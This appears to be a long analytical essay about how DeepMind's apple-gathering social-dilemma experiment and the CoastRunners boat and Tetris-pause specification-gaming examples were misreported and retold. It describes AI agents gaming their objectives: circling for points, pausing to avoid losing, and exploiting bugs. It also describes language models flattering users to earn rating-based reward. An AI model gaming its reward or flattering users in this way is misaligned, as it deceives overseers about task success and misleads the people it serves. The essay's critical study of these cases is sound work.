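Unlike Murphy's playfun, which searched through possible futures and learned very little, DeepMind's apple gatherers learned by trial and error, each alongside a second agent that was also learning. Leibo and his colleagues built them to study social dilemmas, in which people who each pursue their own interests end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. Game theorists usually model such a dilemma as a single choice between cooperating and defecting. Leibo and his colleagues objected that cooperating and defecting each involve many small actions that people have to learn, and that one may be much harder to learn than the other. Within a week, several websites had turned the experiment into a story about a Google AI that becomes aggressive when it fears defeat.

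### The Gathering game

The two players, a red square and a blue square, move around a grid where green squares stand for apples. Collecting an apple earns a player 1 point of reward, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of frames. Players can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hits don't directly change either player's reward, so an agent benefits from firing only because it can collect apples without competition while the other player is gone.

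A game lasts 1,000 steps. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire, or stand still. It sees the coloured squares up to 15 rows ahead and ten columns to each side. Its neural network is small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each in the standard version. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, the network has about 33,600 adjustable numbers.

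Neither agent has a model of the other. Leibo and his colleagues made them independent learners, meaning that each treats the other as part of the environment and learns only from the apples it collects itself. Leibo explained in Bloomberg News' *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017) that the agents also could not infer each other's intent because they had no short-term memory, which means that an agent that is fired at keeps no record of it for the rest of the game.

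The researchers measured aggressiveness by counting shots:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{\text{number of times the agent fires}}{\text{number of steps with both players in the game}}$$

An agent that fires its beam 60 times during 600 steps with both players present has an aggression rate of 0.1. Counting shots alone would make an agent with good aim look peaceful, because it would have no one to fire at after removing its only target. Shots count whether or not they hit anything. In a still from the paper, the blue player points its beam at the spot where the apples grow back while the red player approaches from the south. This counts as aggression even if the beam never touches the red player.

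Leibo and his colleagues varied how long an apple takes to grow back and how long a player stays out of the game after being hit twice. They trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination and compared how often they fired. Agents fired more where apples were scarce, and also where a successful attack removed the rival for longer.

Some invented numbers show why both settings matter. Suppose an agent can pick at most 0.2 apples per step, or one every five steps. If $r$ apples grow back per step, two peaceful agents each collect the smaller of 0.2 and $r/2$, while an agent on its own collects the smaller of 0.2 and $r$. Removing the rival for $N$ steps therefore gains

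$$N\,\big[\min(0.2,\,r) - \min(0.2,\,r/2)\big]$$

apples. When apples are scarce ($r = 0.1$) and a removal lasts 25 steps, the gain is 25 × 0.05, or 1.25 apples. If lining up the shots takes ten steps in which the agent collects nothing, it gives up half an apple, so firing pays. If the removal lasts only five steps, the gain is a quarter of an apple and firing doesn't pay. When apples are plentiful ($r = 0.5$), both agents already pick as fast as they can. Removing the rival then gains nothing, and taking aim wastes two apples.

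The real agents also didn't learn to zap when apples were very abundant, and Leibo and his colleagues gave the same reason, that an agent then can't gather apples as fast as they appear anyway.

### Why it is a dilemma

Suppose each player has to choose a policy before the game starts, either collecting apples peacefully or zapping the rival. This table uses Leibo and colleagues' payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

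| | Rival collects peacefully | Rival zaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player collects peacefully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player zaps** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists have a letter for each outcome. $R$ is the reward when both cooperate (3 here), $P$ the punishment when both defect (1), $T$ the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator (4), and $S$ the "sucker" payoff for the cooperator in that case (0). A game is a social dilemma if

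$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S.$$

Under the first two conditions, a player scores more when both are peaceful than when both zap or when it is the only victim. The third ensures that taking turns zapping is no better than staying peaceful, since two peaceful players share 6 points here and a zapper and its victim share only 4. The last condition requires some reason to defect. Leibo and his colleagues call $T > R$ "greed" and $P > S$ "fear", following earlier work on such games. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, so zapping gives a player more points whatever the rival does, but two zappers get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

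Gathering's rules don't set these payoffs, so the researchers had to measure them. They treated policies from settings with plentiful apples and short removals as the cooperative choice, and policies from settings with scarce apples and long removals as the defecting choice. They then matched the policies against each other in single games and averaged the points. Some settings produced no dilemma, but most of those that did produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two zappers each did better than a victim because they took turns removing each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples.

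The "cooperative" agents in this analysis were only less aggressive than the others. Beam use varies by degree, so the researchers had to set thresholds to sort the agents into two groups.

### Larger networks and hunting wolves

In the second game, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves and chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, and the reward is higher if both are there. The average number of wolves present at a capture rose when the researchers increased either the bonus for joint captures or the distance within which wolves earned the reward. The wolves learned to cooperate either by meeting first and hunting together or by having one find the prey and wait for the other.

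When the researchers varied the size of the agents' networks, agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering but hunted alone less often in Wolfpack. A theorist who looked only at a Prisoner's Dilemma payoff table might expect agents to behave similarly in the two games, since Wolfpack's tables included Prisoner's Dilemmas too.

Leibo and colleagues explained the difference by how hard each behavior is to learn. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player, but it has to aim at a moving target to zap a rival. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder to learn because a joint capture depends on where the partner is, while a solo capture does not. A larger network can learn the harder behavior more easily, whether that is zapping or cooperating.

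This explanation fits both results and is simpler than one based on the character of intelligent machines. But the researchers offered it after seeing the results, compared only two network sizes, and did not report a direct test. One test would be to widen the beam until an agent could hit its rival without aiming. If aiming is the obstacle, agents with small networks should then fire about as often as those with larger ones.

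When the researchers made agents give more weight to later rewards, the agents defected more in both games. In Gathering, this was probably because zapping a rival helps only later, when the agent can collect apples while the rival is away. The researchers also trained some agents with a store of a million past steps instead of the usual 100,000, which gave them more experience of the other agent's behavior. These agents defected less in both games. The researchers say the extra experience in Gathering helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim.

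### An AI that "feels" it will lose

DeepMind's blog post is now dated 2 February 2017, but press coverage began on 9 February, when Bloomberg News reported that the paper had gone online. The claim about feelings appeared at once. Burgess (2017) wrote in the Wired UK article *Google Deep Mind AI adapts to the environment it is in* that the AI could act aggressively when it "feels it is going to lose out". The same article also circulated under a milder title, *DeepMind's AI can learn to act aggressively* (WIRED UK, 2017).

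Other outlets put more emphasis on feeling. ScienceAlert reported that "when DeepMind feels like it's about to lose", it turns to highly aggressive strategies to win. On 13 February, Martin (2017) wrote in *Google's DeepMind becomes 'highly aggressive' when stressed warns search giant* that it chose such strategies "in fear of losing". TechTheLead's *Google's New AI Gets Aggresive When He's Bound To Lose* added that the AI seeks revenge.

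An agent in Gathering cannot lose in the sense these reports suggest, because its reward depends only on how many apples it collects. It gets more reward for collecting ten apples while its rival collects fifty than for collecting nine while its rival collects none. The agent also has no memory, so it could not keep count of who was ahead, and the paper mentions no scoreboard that it could see. The researchers never compared agents that were behind with agents that were ahead. Revenge is even less plausible, since the agent keeps no record of being attacked.

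Burgess' phrase "lose out" can be read more charitably. When apples are scarce, an agent that never fires collects fewer than it could, and training corrects this. Without the word "feels", Burgess' wording is a fair summary of the result.

Some of the emotional language came from the researchers. Leibo and colleagues used "greed" and "fear" as names for two inequalities between payoffs, and wrote of policies that carry out the agents' "strategic intentions". They also warned that their simple agents have no internal variables that correspond directly to psychological factors such as trust or emotion, and that the model covers only cooperation that arises "by habit" rather than through conscious deliberation.

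News coverage dropped these qualifications. Burgess had quoted a sentence about "the greed motivation" and credited it to the paper. ScienceAlert and HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* joined that sentence to a remark Leibo had made to Wired, as if he had said both. The articles therefore give the impression that Leibo called his programs greedy in an interview, without explaining that greed means $T > R$.

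"Highly aggressive" is also the researchers' phrase. They had defined aggression as frequent use of the beam, and they applied the phrase to policies learned where apples were scarce or players were removed from the game for a long time. But "stress" appears to be the journalists' addition. Protothema's *Google's new AI has learned to become "Highly Aggressive" in stressful situations* (2017), which repeats ScienceAlert's text, shows that the word was in circulation by 14 February, along with the question "Is this how Skynet starts?" (Skynet is the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films). In the experiment, the "stressful situations" were longer waits for apples to grow back or longer removals from the game.

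Martin and ScienceAlert also wrote about "DeepMind" as if it were a program rather than a company. Martin described an AI called DeepMind that had beaten a Go champion and was now continuing "its ruthless streak". AlphaGo and the apple gatherers were separate programs, and the gatherers started from random play. Treating them as one gives readers the impression that the AI that mastered Go started using a weapon a year later.

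### Apples that grew back

Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017) reported on 9 February that the two agents were "quite peaceful at the start" and became more aggressive as the pile of fruit dwindled. ScienceAlert said they turned on each other "as soon as the apples began to dwindle". By 13 March, Nature World News (2017), relying on ScienceAlert, had reported that the agents attacked when the apples "were starting to run out". These accounts give the impression that a single pair of agents became aggressive as their supply of apples shrank.

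Gathering has no fixed supply of apples to use up. Within any one setting, every apple grew back after the same delay throughout training. The researchers compared agents trained where apples grew back quickly with agents trained where they grew back slowly. This comparison may show that agents trained with scarce apples are more aggressive, but it doesn't show how an agent trained with plentiful apples would act if they became scarce.

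Leibo and colleagues found that the differences between settings appeared quite early in training and mostly persisted. When further learning changed the rate of firing, the rate almost always went up. So agents did often become more aggressive with practice, but not because the apples were running out. Untrained agents also fired, because they picked among eight actions at random. About one action in eight was a shot, though few of these shots can have hit anyone.

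Behavior might also have changed within a single game. A trained agent might collect when it sees an apple and fire when it sees none, which would look a little like the press accounts. The paper's measure averages over a stretch of play, so it can't show whether this happened. To work out the payoff tables, the researchers put agents from settings with plentiful apples into settings with scarce apples, but they reported the points scored and not whether those agents began to fire.

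The confusion is understandable because the researchers' own blog post is ambiguous. Leibo and colleagues wrote that "as the number of apples is reduced, the agents learn" that tagging the rival may be better. They had reduced the number from one training setting to another, but the sentence can equally be read as describing a change that the same two agents experience during play. Gizmodo's *Google Test Of AI's Killer Instinct Shows We Should Be Very Careful* used similar wording, describing attacks "as the little green dots became more scarce".

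The mistake changes what the clip would show about risk. The experiment showed that training conditions shape what agents learn, and a developer can at least examine those conditions beforehand. It did not show trained agents behaving well while resources lasted and then turning on each other in use. That result would be worrying, because a developer could test a system when resources were plentiful and discover the aggression only later.

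### Does more intelligence mean more aggression?

On 16 February, Anderson (2017) opened *Google's Artificial Intelligence Getting "Greedy," And "Aggressive* by asking whether AI will become more aggressive and selfish "the more intelligent it becomes", and answered that DeepMind's results suggest it might. HuffPost UK reported that agents with more sophisticated networks were more aggressive. ScienceAlert and HuffPost UK also described Wolfpack, but left out that larger networks made the wolves cooperate more. On 22 February, OODA Loop's *Google's new AI has learned to become "highly aggressive" in stressful situations* (2017) republished an extract from ScienceAlert that covered only the apple game.

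The researchers also introduced the link to intelligence. They wrote that the number of hidden units in a network "may be interpreted as" the agents' cognitive capacity, and in their blog post they used the term without that hedge. In the experiment, cognitive capacity means how much a very small network can learn about aiming at a coloured square. Journalists then shortened the term to "intelligent".

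Even as the researchers interpret it, the result is mixed. A larger network made agents fight more in one game and cooperate more in the other. More stored experience, which could be called intelligence about as reasonably as network size, made them more cooperative in both. ScienceAlert said the more intelligent agents were more aggressive because they were better able to learn from their environment. It didn't mention the result for stored experience, which suggests the opposite.

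REINS, a research project on responsible intelligent systems at Utrecht University, got the findings backwards in *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma*, a post published on 10 February 2017. The post said that greater complexity led to more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Its author, who mentioned having once run the same experiment with a master's student, professed surprise that the researchers were surprised, because anyone who looked at the games would find the outcome fairly obvious. If an expert can find the reverse of a result obvious, the real result is presumably less obvious than it looks, which gives some support to the researchers' view that the payoffs alone don't determine the outcome. The post was sounder than most of the coverage in warning readers not to credit the system with compassion or morality, when all one can say for now is that "it optimises a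 function".

### Forty million steps

According to Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful*, the agents competed in "40 million rounds" of the game, and Anderson wrote of millions of video game sessions. But the researchers trained their agents for 40 million steps, which is 40,000 games per setting at 1,000 steps a game.

ScienceAlert, TechTheLead and Anderson also used the phrase "40 million turns". This is defensible if a turn means one action by each player, but many readers will take a turn to mean a whole game. Burgess correctly wrote "40 million in-game steps" on the first day. Morris (2017) wrote of "thousands of iterations" in *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, a report for Fortune on 12 February, which agrees with the "many thousands of times" in the researchers' blog post.

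The error makes the experiment sound bigger and might make the aggression look like the result of almost endless practice. It affects the argument less than the other errors do, since the agents learned to fire because it brought them apples, whether they played 40,000 games or 40 million.

### Reports that kept both halves

Much of the early coverage was good. The main text of the Bloomberg News report says that the researchers controlled how often apples appeared, gives the network result for both games, and includes the explanation about aiming. It also quotes Leibo's remark that whether agents cooperate depends strongly on their environment. But the headline is about robots that kill, and the report opens with a question about what "our robot overlords" will do with us. TechCentral published the same agency text under an even more alarming title, *Will robots kill us?* (2017). No player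 in Gathering dies, and a zapped player returns after a pause.

SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind's AIs can fight or cooperate* (2017) reported on 9 February that neither agent received a direct reward for firing, which readers need to know to make sense of the experiment. The Verge Today's *Google's DeepMind pits AI against AI*, a copy of The Verge's report from the same day, answers "Unsurprisingly, they do both" to the question of whether the agents fight or cooperate. IBTimes UK's *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI* also opened neutrally, with the social dilemmas. Engadget wrote of a dwindling pile, but it correctly explained why a larger network helps an agent aim. Quartz opened by asking readers to imagine they were about to lose a game they cared about. However, it reported the Wolfpack result in full, and its phrase "more scarce scenarios" fits a comparison between settings.

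The most accurate and most misleading claims often appeared in the same article. Gizmodo put "killer instinct" in its headline, then reported that the larger network made the wolves learn to cooperate much faster. Readers who saw only the headline would have come away with the opposite impression.

IFLScience later tried to correct the story. It said the study was about how cooperation evolves and described Wolfpack at some length. It attributed the phrase "highly aggressive" to a sentence in the paper that contains only "aggressive policies", although the exact phrase appears a little later in the paper.

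Leibo and his co-authors do not seem to have replied publicly to the alarming coverage. His known comments come from the reports of 9 February, before most of it appeared. He told Wired UK that, in this model, an agent's surroundings and learning are enough to produce behavior that resembles people's in some ways. He also suggested that such models might one day help a city predict how a new traffic light would affect traffic. ScienceAlert, Quartz and HuffPost UK repeated the remark about human-like behavior, and Quartz took it as an unnerving sign that humans and machines respond to competition in much the same way.

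His most useful comment, made to Bloomberg News, was that the agents had no short-term memory and could not infer anything about each other's intent. He added that it would be interesting to build agents that could reason about others' beliefs and goals. Gizmodo quoted the second remark but left out the first. If more journalists had included the first, it would have been hard to tell the story of an AI that senses defeat.

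### The apples as an argument about risk

HuffPost UK introduced the experiment with warnings from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about AI's threat to human existence, and presented it as an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines. ScienceAlert concluded that AI systems with competing interests could end up in "an all-out war" unless their designers balance their objectives against the good of humanity. Its example was traffic lights that slow cars down and driverless cars that look for the fastest route. The worry is reasonable, but the apple agents only loosely illustrate it, because they had the same objective and competed for the same apples.

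ZME Science went further, arguing that a machine acting "rationally" will not act in humanity's best interest. It wondered whether an AI taught to act like a human must turn into a giant paperclip machine, a reference to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything else to do so. The Gathering agents resembled that AI in one way, because they learned to get another player out of the way when it helped them collect more apples, although nobody rewarded them for doing it. The result shows that such behavior can emerge, but it doesn't extend to humanity's interests, because no human had any stake in the apples and the researchers gave the agents no reason to care about anyone else's interests.

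Ken Payne, a scholar of strategy, used the experiment more carefully in an essay published on 15 February. Despite its title, *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines* (Payne, 2017) mostly explains why the comparison with people fails. He argued that humans learned to cooperate under the pressure of war between groups, which favoured large groups that held together, and that they developed empathy and a sense of what others believe. The apple agents have no such history. He still thought that groups of AI systems would face similar problems, including scarce resources and the need to work out what others will do. Gathering models scarce resources, but its agents could not work out what others would do. Researchers came closer to that only later, when they put language models into simulated conflicts.

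Mike Loukides of the technology publisher O'Reilly thought people were concluding far too much from the clip. In *Artificial intelligence*, published on 22 February, Loukides (2017) asked what the experiment tells us and replied, "nothing at all". If a game lets players fire lasers, he argued, an AI that plays it will fire them, and nobody should expect it to have moral qualms. The World Economic Forum republished his essay under a headline that included the words "AI learned to betray others", although the agents in Gathering had made no agreement that either could betray.

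Loukides was right that the shooting reveals nothing about malice. He also reasonably inferred from the study that a computer would shoot only where shooting is an efficient way to win, and never because it is scared. But that inference contradicts his "nothing at all". All the agents had the beam, and those that learned among plentiful apples used it less, so the experiment shows something about when a capacity for harm gets used, even if the setting is a toy.

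He advised against giving AI systems guns. Following that advice in Gathering would end the zapping but not the conflict over scarce apples. Leibo and colleagues mention that in other situations an agent can defect without a weapon, by standing in a rival's way.

Loukides also said that an AI would refrain from shooting only if someone had programmed it with a "guilt module", which as far as he knew didn't exist. A year later, a group including Leibo and his co-author Thore Graepel tried something close to one. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation* (2018), they gave agents an aversion to unequal outcomes, modelled on a preference many people show in experiments, and found that this promoted cooperation in several types of sequential social dilemma.

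## How the boat and Tetris stories passed into lists, articles, talks and books

Journalists turned the apple gatherers into a story about fear and revenge within about a week. The boat and Tetris stories changed more slowly, over twelve years, and AI researchers who knew the original sources well were among those who changed them.

Murphy's program came first, and commenters in an online discussion in April 2013, the month he published, were already using it to argue about badly chosen objectives. Their main example was Mario's leap into a pit, not Tetris. One explained that the leap made sense under the objective the program had learned, but not under ours. The same commenter compared it with a thought experiment about a machine meant to make people happy that ends up producing smiling faces, and preferred Murphy's case because it could be tested. Another offered the program as a reply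 to people who insist that their own AI would never do anything so stupid.

Someone remarked that the Tetris program would still have paused the game even if it had searched far enough ahead to complete lines. That is probably true once the screen is nearly full, but a program that could complete lines might never have reached that point.

The commenters also noticed that the program had learned its objective from a person's play, a detail most later retellings leave out. One asked whether this made Murphy's joke paper a contribution to "friendly AI", a name used at the time for research on making powerful AI safe.

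On 25 March 2018, a reader of the technology news site Slashdot (2018) reduced the Tetris story to one line: "My favorite is the tetris bot that just presses pause before he loses". The reader left out Murphy, his recording and the learned objective, and called the program "he".

### Krakovna's list

Eight days later, on 2 April, Krakovna (2018) published the blog post *Specification gaming examples in AI*. It merged several scattered lists into one public spreadsheet, with a form for submitting more examples, which made such cases much easier to find. The spreadsheet began with 30 examples and had about 50 when she looked back on the project around the start of 2020. A later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62, the newest from 2021.

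Krakovna decided what qualified, and she wanted behavior that was clearly a hack, not just a poor solution. In the post, she called the boat "a classic example" only sixteen months after OpenAI published it.

The spreadsheet gives each case a title, a short description, the original source and, where there is one, a link to a picture or video. The boat's description is of an agent that goes in a circle hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. It omits the fire and the comparison with human scores. The full Tetris description is "PlayFun algorithm pauses the game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing".

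The last three words attribute a motive to the program. They are defensible, since playfun had simulated the end of the game, but a reader who doesn't know how the program worked will probably take them to mean that it disliked losing or that someone had told it not to lose. The same list includes another of Murphy's results, in which the program "deliberately dies" in Bubble Bobble to reach the place where the character reappears. This entry shows that playfun had no general tendency to stay alive, but people who retell the pause story rarely mention it.

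In her retrospective, Krakovna estimated that she had spent about ten hours on the list and said it had caught on more than she expected. She attributed this to the standard format, contributions from readers, and people's enjoyment of reading about AI cheating. She concluded that outreach material on AI safety is more likely to have an impact if it is fun and easy to use.

She also argued for collecting many examples, because people who hear about a single case often answer that the designer could simply close the loophole. Seeing 50 cases makes it easier to understand that closing loopholes one at a time doesn't scale. This is a good argument for the list, but journalists and speakers usually take only one or a few cases from it. A listener who hears only about the boat can fairly reply that OpenAI should have rewarded progress round the course.

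Another user described a more modest benefit. Before the list existed, he had to make up an example whenever he explained AI risk, and he couldn't be sure that anything like it had ever happened. The list gave him real cases with sources. One case is enough for that purpose if he retells it accurately.

### The list reaches the press

The list got a second wave of attention in late 2018, after Jim Crawford, who makes the puzzle series Frog Fractions, and other developers and journalists shared it on Twitter. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* covered both clips. It quoted Krakovna's sentence about the classic example, the boat. It also explained that Murphy had "used high scores" to teach programs to play, and that the program playing Tetris dropped pieces as fast as possible because each one earned a few points.

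The remark about points for each piece comes from Murphy, and most short versions omit it. The remark about high scores is wrong, because the program inferred its objective from his play. The error makes the pause harder to understand, since pausing earns no points. Counters probably kept running during the pause, and a writer who leaves them out needs another explanation. Kotaku's was that the program wanted "to prevent itself from ever losing". Other versions of the story may have gained the instruction not to lose for the same reason.

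The blogger Jason Kottke also picked the Tetris program out of the spreadsheet. *How AI Agents Cheat* (2018) quotes him connecting it with the "Lebowski Theorem", a joke that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward. The joke is named after the idle hero of a film. Kottke conceded that the programs on the list hadn't necessarily hacked their rewards, but thought they had taken the easiest path to their goals. Laziness is a poor explanation of the pause, though, because Playfun searched just as much while the game was paused.

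That December, Vox published Kelsey Piper's long introduction to AI risk, which TheWAY (2018) reposted as *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*. The article drew on Krakovna's list but used neither clip. Its examples were simulated creatures that grew into tall poles instead of jumping, a program that exploited a glitch to make a key reappear in Montezuma's Revenge, a program that claimed credit for other valuable items in its game, and a bug that let a program earn nearly a million points in Q*bert.

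Later in the article, she wrote that AI systems will work to preserve themselves and gather resources, and that they "already do that", in the form of "weird glitches in games". Her four examples loosely fit the claim about gathering resources, if points count as resources, but none shows a program preserving itself. The Tetris pause would have been a misleading example of self-preservation, because the same program sacrificed lives in other games whenever that served its objective.

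### A shaping reward and an incident report

In their April 2020 article on specification gaming, Krakovna and eight colleagues at DeepMind used the boat story but left out Tetris. They didn't mention that the boat caught fire or that it outscored human players. They also described the boat's points as a shaping reward, although OpenAI had used the game's own score.

They were sorting cases by cause and needed an example of badly designed shaping. The spreadsheet had two that fitted better, because in both of them engineers had added the reward that caused the problem. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal. Ng and colleagues described a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it.

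Neither case has a link to footage in the spreadsheet, whereas the boat does. In fact, all four of the real failures that Krakovna and colleagues chose for the article have one: the boat, the flipped Lego block, the hand that only seemed to grasp an object and the walking robot that slid along on its side. Only 28 of the 62 entries in the later copy have any picture or video. If someone drew four entries at random from that copy, the chance of getting four with footage would be

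$$\frac{28}{62}\times\frac{27}{61}\times\frac{26}{60}\times\frac{25}{59}\approx 0.037,$$

or about one in 27. The writers weren't drawing at random, of course, and an article with animations needs cases that someone has filmed. This is one simple way in which a filmed case can displace a better one.

The boat also has its own entry in the AI Incident Database, Incident 65, titled *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games*. The only report attached is OpenAI's post. The entry alleges that OpenAI "developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed OpenAI". It is unclear what the harm was, other than possibly a disappointing benchmark result.

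The entry classifies the boat under several schemes, two of which describe the problem quite differently. One lists it as "Specification", meaning that the system's behavior didn't match what its designers intended, which fits OpenAI's account. The other, which the database marks as machine-classified, lists it as AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", with the AI as the main cause and the timing as "Post-deployment". This classification treats the agent as responsible for an objective that OpenAI chose.

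The software that matches incidents by the wording of their reports suggests gender bias in Google Translate and an alleged weakness in how Tesla's Autopilot recognises lanes as similar to the boat incident. People use both products, whereas the boat was part of a research experiment.

### A textbook and a think tank

The boat has since become teaching material. In September 2025, Broadview Press published a case study on it to accompany a textbook on AI and value alignment. The case study is one of the more faithful retellings, and keeps the fire, the higher score and OpenAI's assumption that earning points would go with finishing the race. However, it calls CoastRunners "an Atari boat racing game", when it was a browser game. The mistake is understandable, because Atari games were the usual test for this kind of learning.

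A retelling published by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, changes the point of the story. Its author writes that CoastRunners "doesn't require the player to cross the finish line to win", so the agent "didn't bother with that nicety". But the story depends on the difference between scoring points and winning the race. If circling in the lagoon counts as winning, the agent played well and nothing went wrong. The same author later describes the agent's strategy as "not trying to win the race", which is closer to what OpenAI reported.

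### "That boat was willing"

Jack Clark gave the most striking new version in an October 2025 speech at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and later published the text in his newsletter. It isn't strictly a retelling, because Clark wrote the original post with Amodei. By the time of the speech, the two had helped found the AI company Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive.

In 2016, OpenAI described three targets in an isolated lagoon and an agent that got its high score "despite repeatedly catching on fire". In Clark's version nine years later, the boat goes to the centre of the course and drives through a single "high-score barrel". It then makes a hard turn, bounces off some walls and sets itself on fire "so it could run over the high score barrel again". Clark added that the boat "was willing to keep setting itself on fire" as long as it achieved its goal, the high score.

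The second version turns the fire from a mishap that doesn't stop the agent from scoring into something the boat does on purpose to reach the next barrel. Nothing in the 2016 post suggests that burning helped the boat reach a target.

"Willing" also implies that the boat accepted a loss. OpenAI never reported what fire did in the game, so it is unclear whether there was one. If burning took away no points and didn't slow the boat, training gave the agent no reason to avoid it. If burning did slow the boat, the agent lost some points, but training still favoured circling because it scored more. That could be called willingness in a weak sense, but a listener is likely to picture something closer to a fanatic who knows that fire is terrible and drives into it anyway, even though the agent's reward contained no information about how people feel about burning boats.

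Clark might answer that his argument doesn't need the word. In a preamble to the published speech, he wrote that it isn't "load-bearing" for him whether AI systems are really self-aware. He is frightened because something complicated is happening inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict. That is a reasonable position on modern language models, but it fits the boat less well. Although the boat's designers failed to predict its behavior, they explained it in a paragraph once they had seen it.

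Clark used the boat to make a point about chatbots. He said AI systems develop more complicated goals as they get smarter, and behave strangely when those goals don't match our preferences and the situation. He gave the example of a friend who has manic episodes and sometimes announces that he will apply to work in Antarctica or sell everything he owns. Clark said a modern AI system responds "you're absolutely right!", while he tells his friend to sleep on it and call the next day.

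Clark then turned to the boat, recalling that Amodei had said "I love this boat" because "it explains the safety problem". He asked whether the boat differed from a language model optimising "some confusing reward function" that correlates with being helpful in a conversation. He answered that it didn't, using the chatbot phrase "You're absolutely right".

The comparison works in one respect, because developers train both kinds of system on a proxy for what people want. Clark had better evidence for this later in the same newsletter, where he summarised a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon of flattery by AI models. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more often than humans did, and that people rated the flattering answers as 9 per cent better. If a company trains a model on ratings like these, agreeing with users will earn reward much as hitting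 targets earned the boat points. Unlike the boat example, the study covers many current models and suggests where the loophole is.

But "there isn't" goes too far. The boat's score followed fixed rules, and OpenAI could have discovered the problem by playing the game for points. Nobody can write down a rule for being helpful to a person in a manic episode, so developers rely heavily on human judgments of the answers. OpenAI proposed using human judgments as one of its remedies for the boat in 2016. If training on such judgments causes flattery, developers have replaced an obvious fault with one that is harder to see, because the raters like the result. That is arguably more worrying than Clark's version, in which nothing has changed.

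The boat example also does not support his claim that smarter systems develop more complicated goals, because OpenAI gave the boat one simple objective.

### How people responded to the speech

The public argument that followed was mostly about Clark's motives and his image of AI as a "mysterious creature". David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for people who want AI to develop faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, wrote in *AI #138 Part 2* that Clark had given "a sincere, excellent speech".

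In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Ingram collected more reactions and found Clark's openness refreshing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, thought the speech was a good guide to what many people at AI laboratories believe. A user on X objected that the speech "unnecessarily mystifies what are fundamentally engineered systems" that do exactly what their designers built them to do. Another user compared Clark to Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had claimed three years earlier that the company's AI was sentient.

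None of the reactions Ingram quotes mentions the boat, though it is a good answer to the first user on X. The boat was an engineered system with nothing mystical about it, and it still didn't do what its engineers wanted. That answer works better without the word "willing", which invites the objection the user was making.

One commentary did discuss the sentence about willingness, but it was written by a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from detailed instructions to look for metaphors. In *Import AI 431 Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), the model objected that Clark had presented a technical bug as "alien, single-minded intent". The criticism is fair within its limits, but it isn't evidence of how Clark's audience understood the line.

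### What people added and left out

| Account | Clip | Detail added or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Slashdot reader, 2018 | Tetris | Dropped Murphy's recording and the learned objective; called the program "he" |
| Krakovna's list | Tetris | Added the purpose "to avoid losing" |
| Kotaku | Tetris | Replaced the learned objective with high scores |
| Kottke | Tetris | Added a search for the easiest path |
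| Cracked | Tetris | Added a decision to give up |
| Various other retellings | Tetris | Added an order to survive or not to lose |
| Krakovna's list | Boat | Dropped the fire and the comparison with human players |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | Boat | Added a shaping reward; dropped the fire and the comparison with human players |
| AI Incident Database | Boat | Added deployment and harm to OpenAI |
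| Manhattan Institute | Boat | Added that a player can win without finishing |
| Broadview Press | Boat | Turned a browser game into an Atari game |
| Clark, 2025 | Boat | Added willingness and fire as a means to an end; dropped two of the three targets |

The Tetris story has changed more in retelling than the boat story, mostly in its explanation of why the program paused. The likely reason, a set of counters that kept running, is hard to explain in one line. OpenAI's original post explained the boat's behavior in plain terms, so people who retell that story have less to fill in. Apart from Clark's, their mistakes are more often about the setting or who chose the reward.

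### Why these two and not the others

Krakovna's list has several other programs that, like the boat, collect points in a loop. In Elevator Action, an agent stays on the first floor and kills the first enemy over and over. In Montezuma's Revenge, another stays in the treasure room and collects points without limit. A pinball program nudges the table so that the ball keeps passing over the same switch. Any of these would illustrate the same problem, but the textbook and the speech use the boat.

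Footage helped the stories spread, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Tetris entry in the spreadsheet has no video link, though Murphy did release recordings. The spreadsheet does link to a video of another of his results, in which playfun was about to lose a hockey game and forced a draw by exploiting a bug that made an opposing player disappear. That story is arguably stranger than the pause, but neither Kotaku nor Kottke chose it.

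A more important reason may be that both stories need little explanation. Most people know that a boat race has a finish and that Tetris ends when the screen fills up, so they can see at once what the program should have done, whereas the hockey story requires explaining a bug. The Tetris description also ends like a joke and is one of the two shortest on the list.

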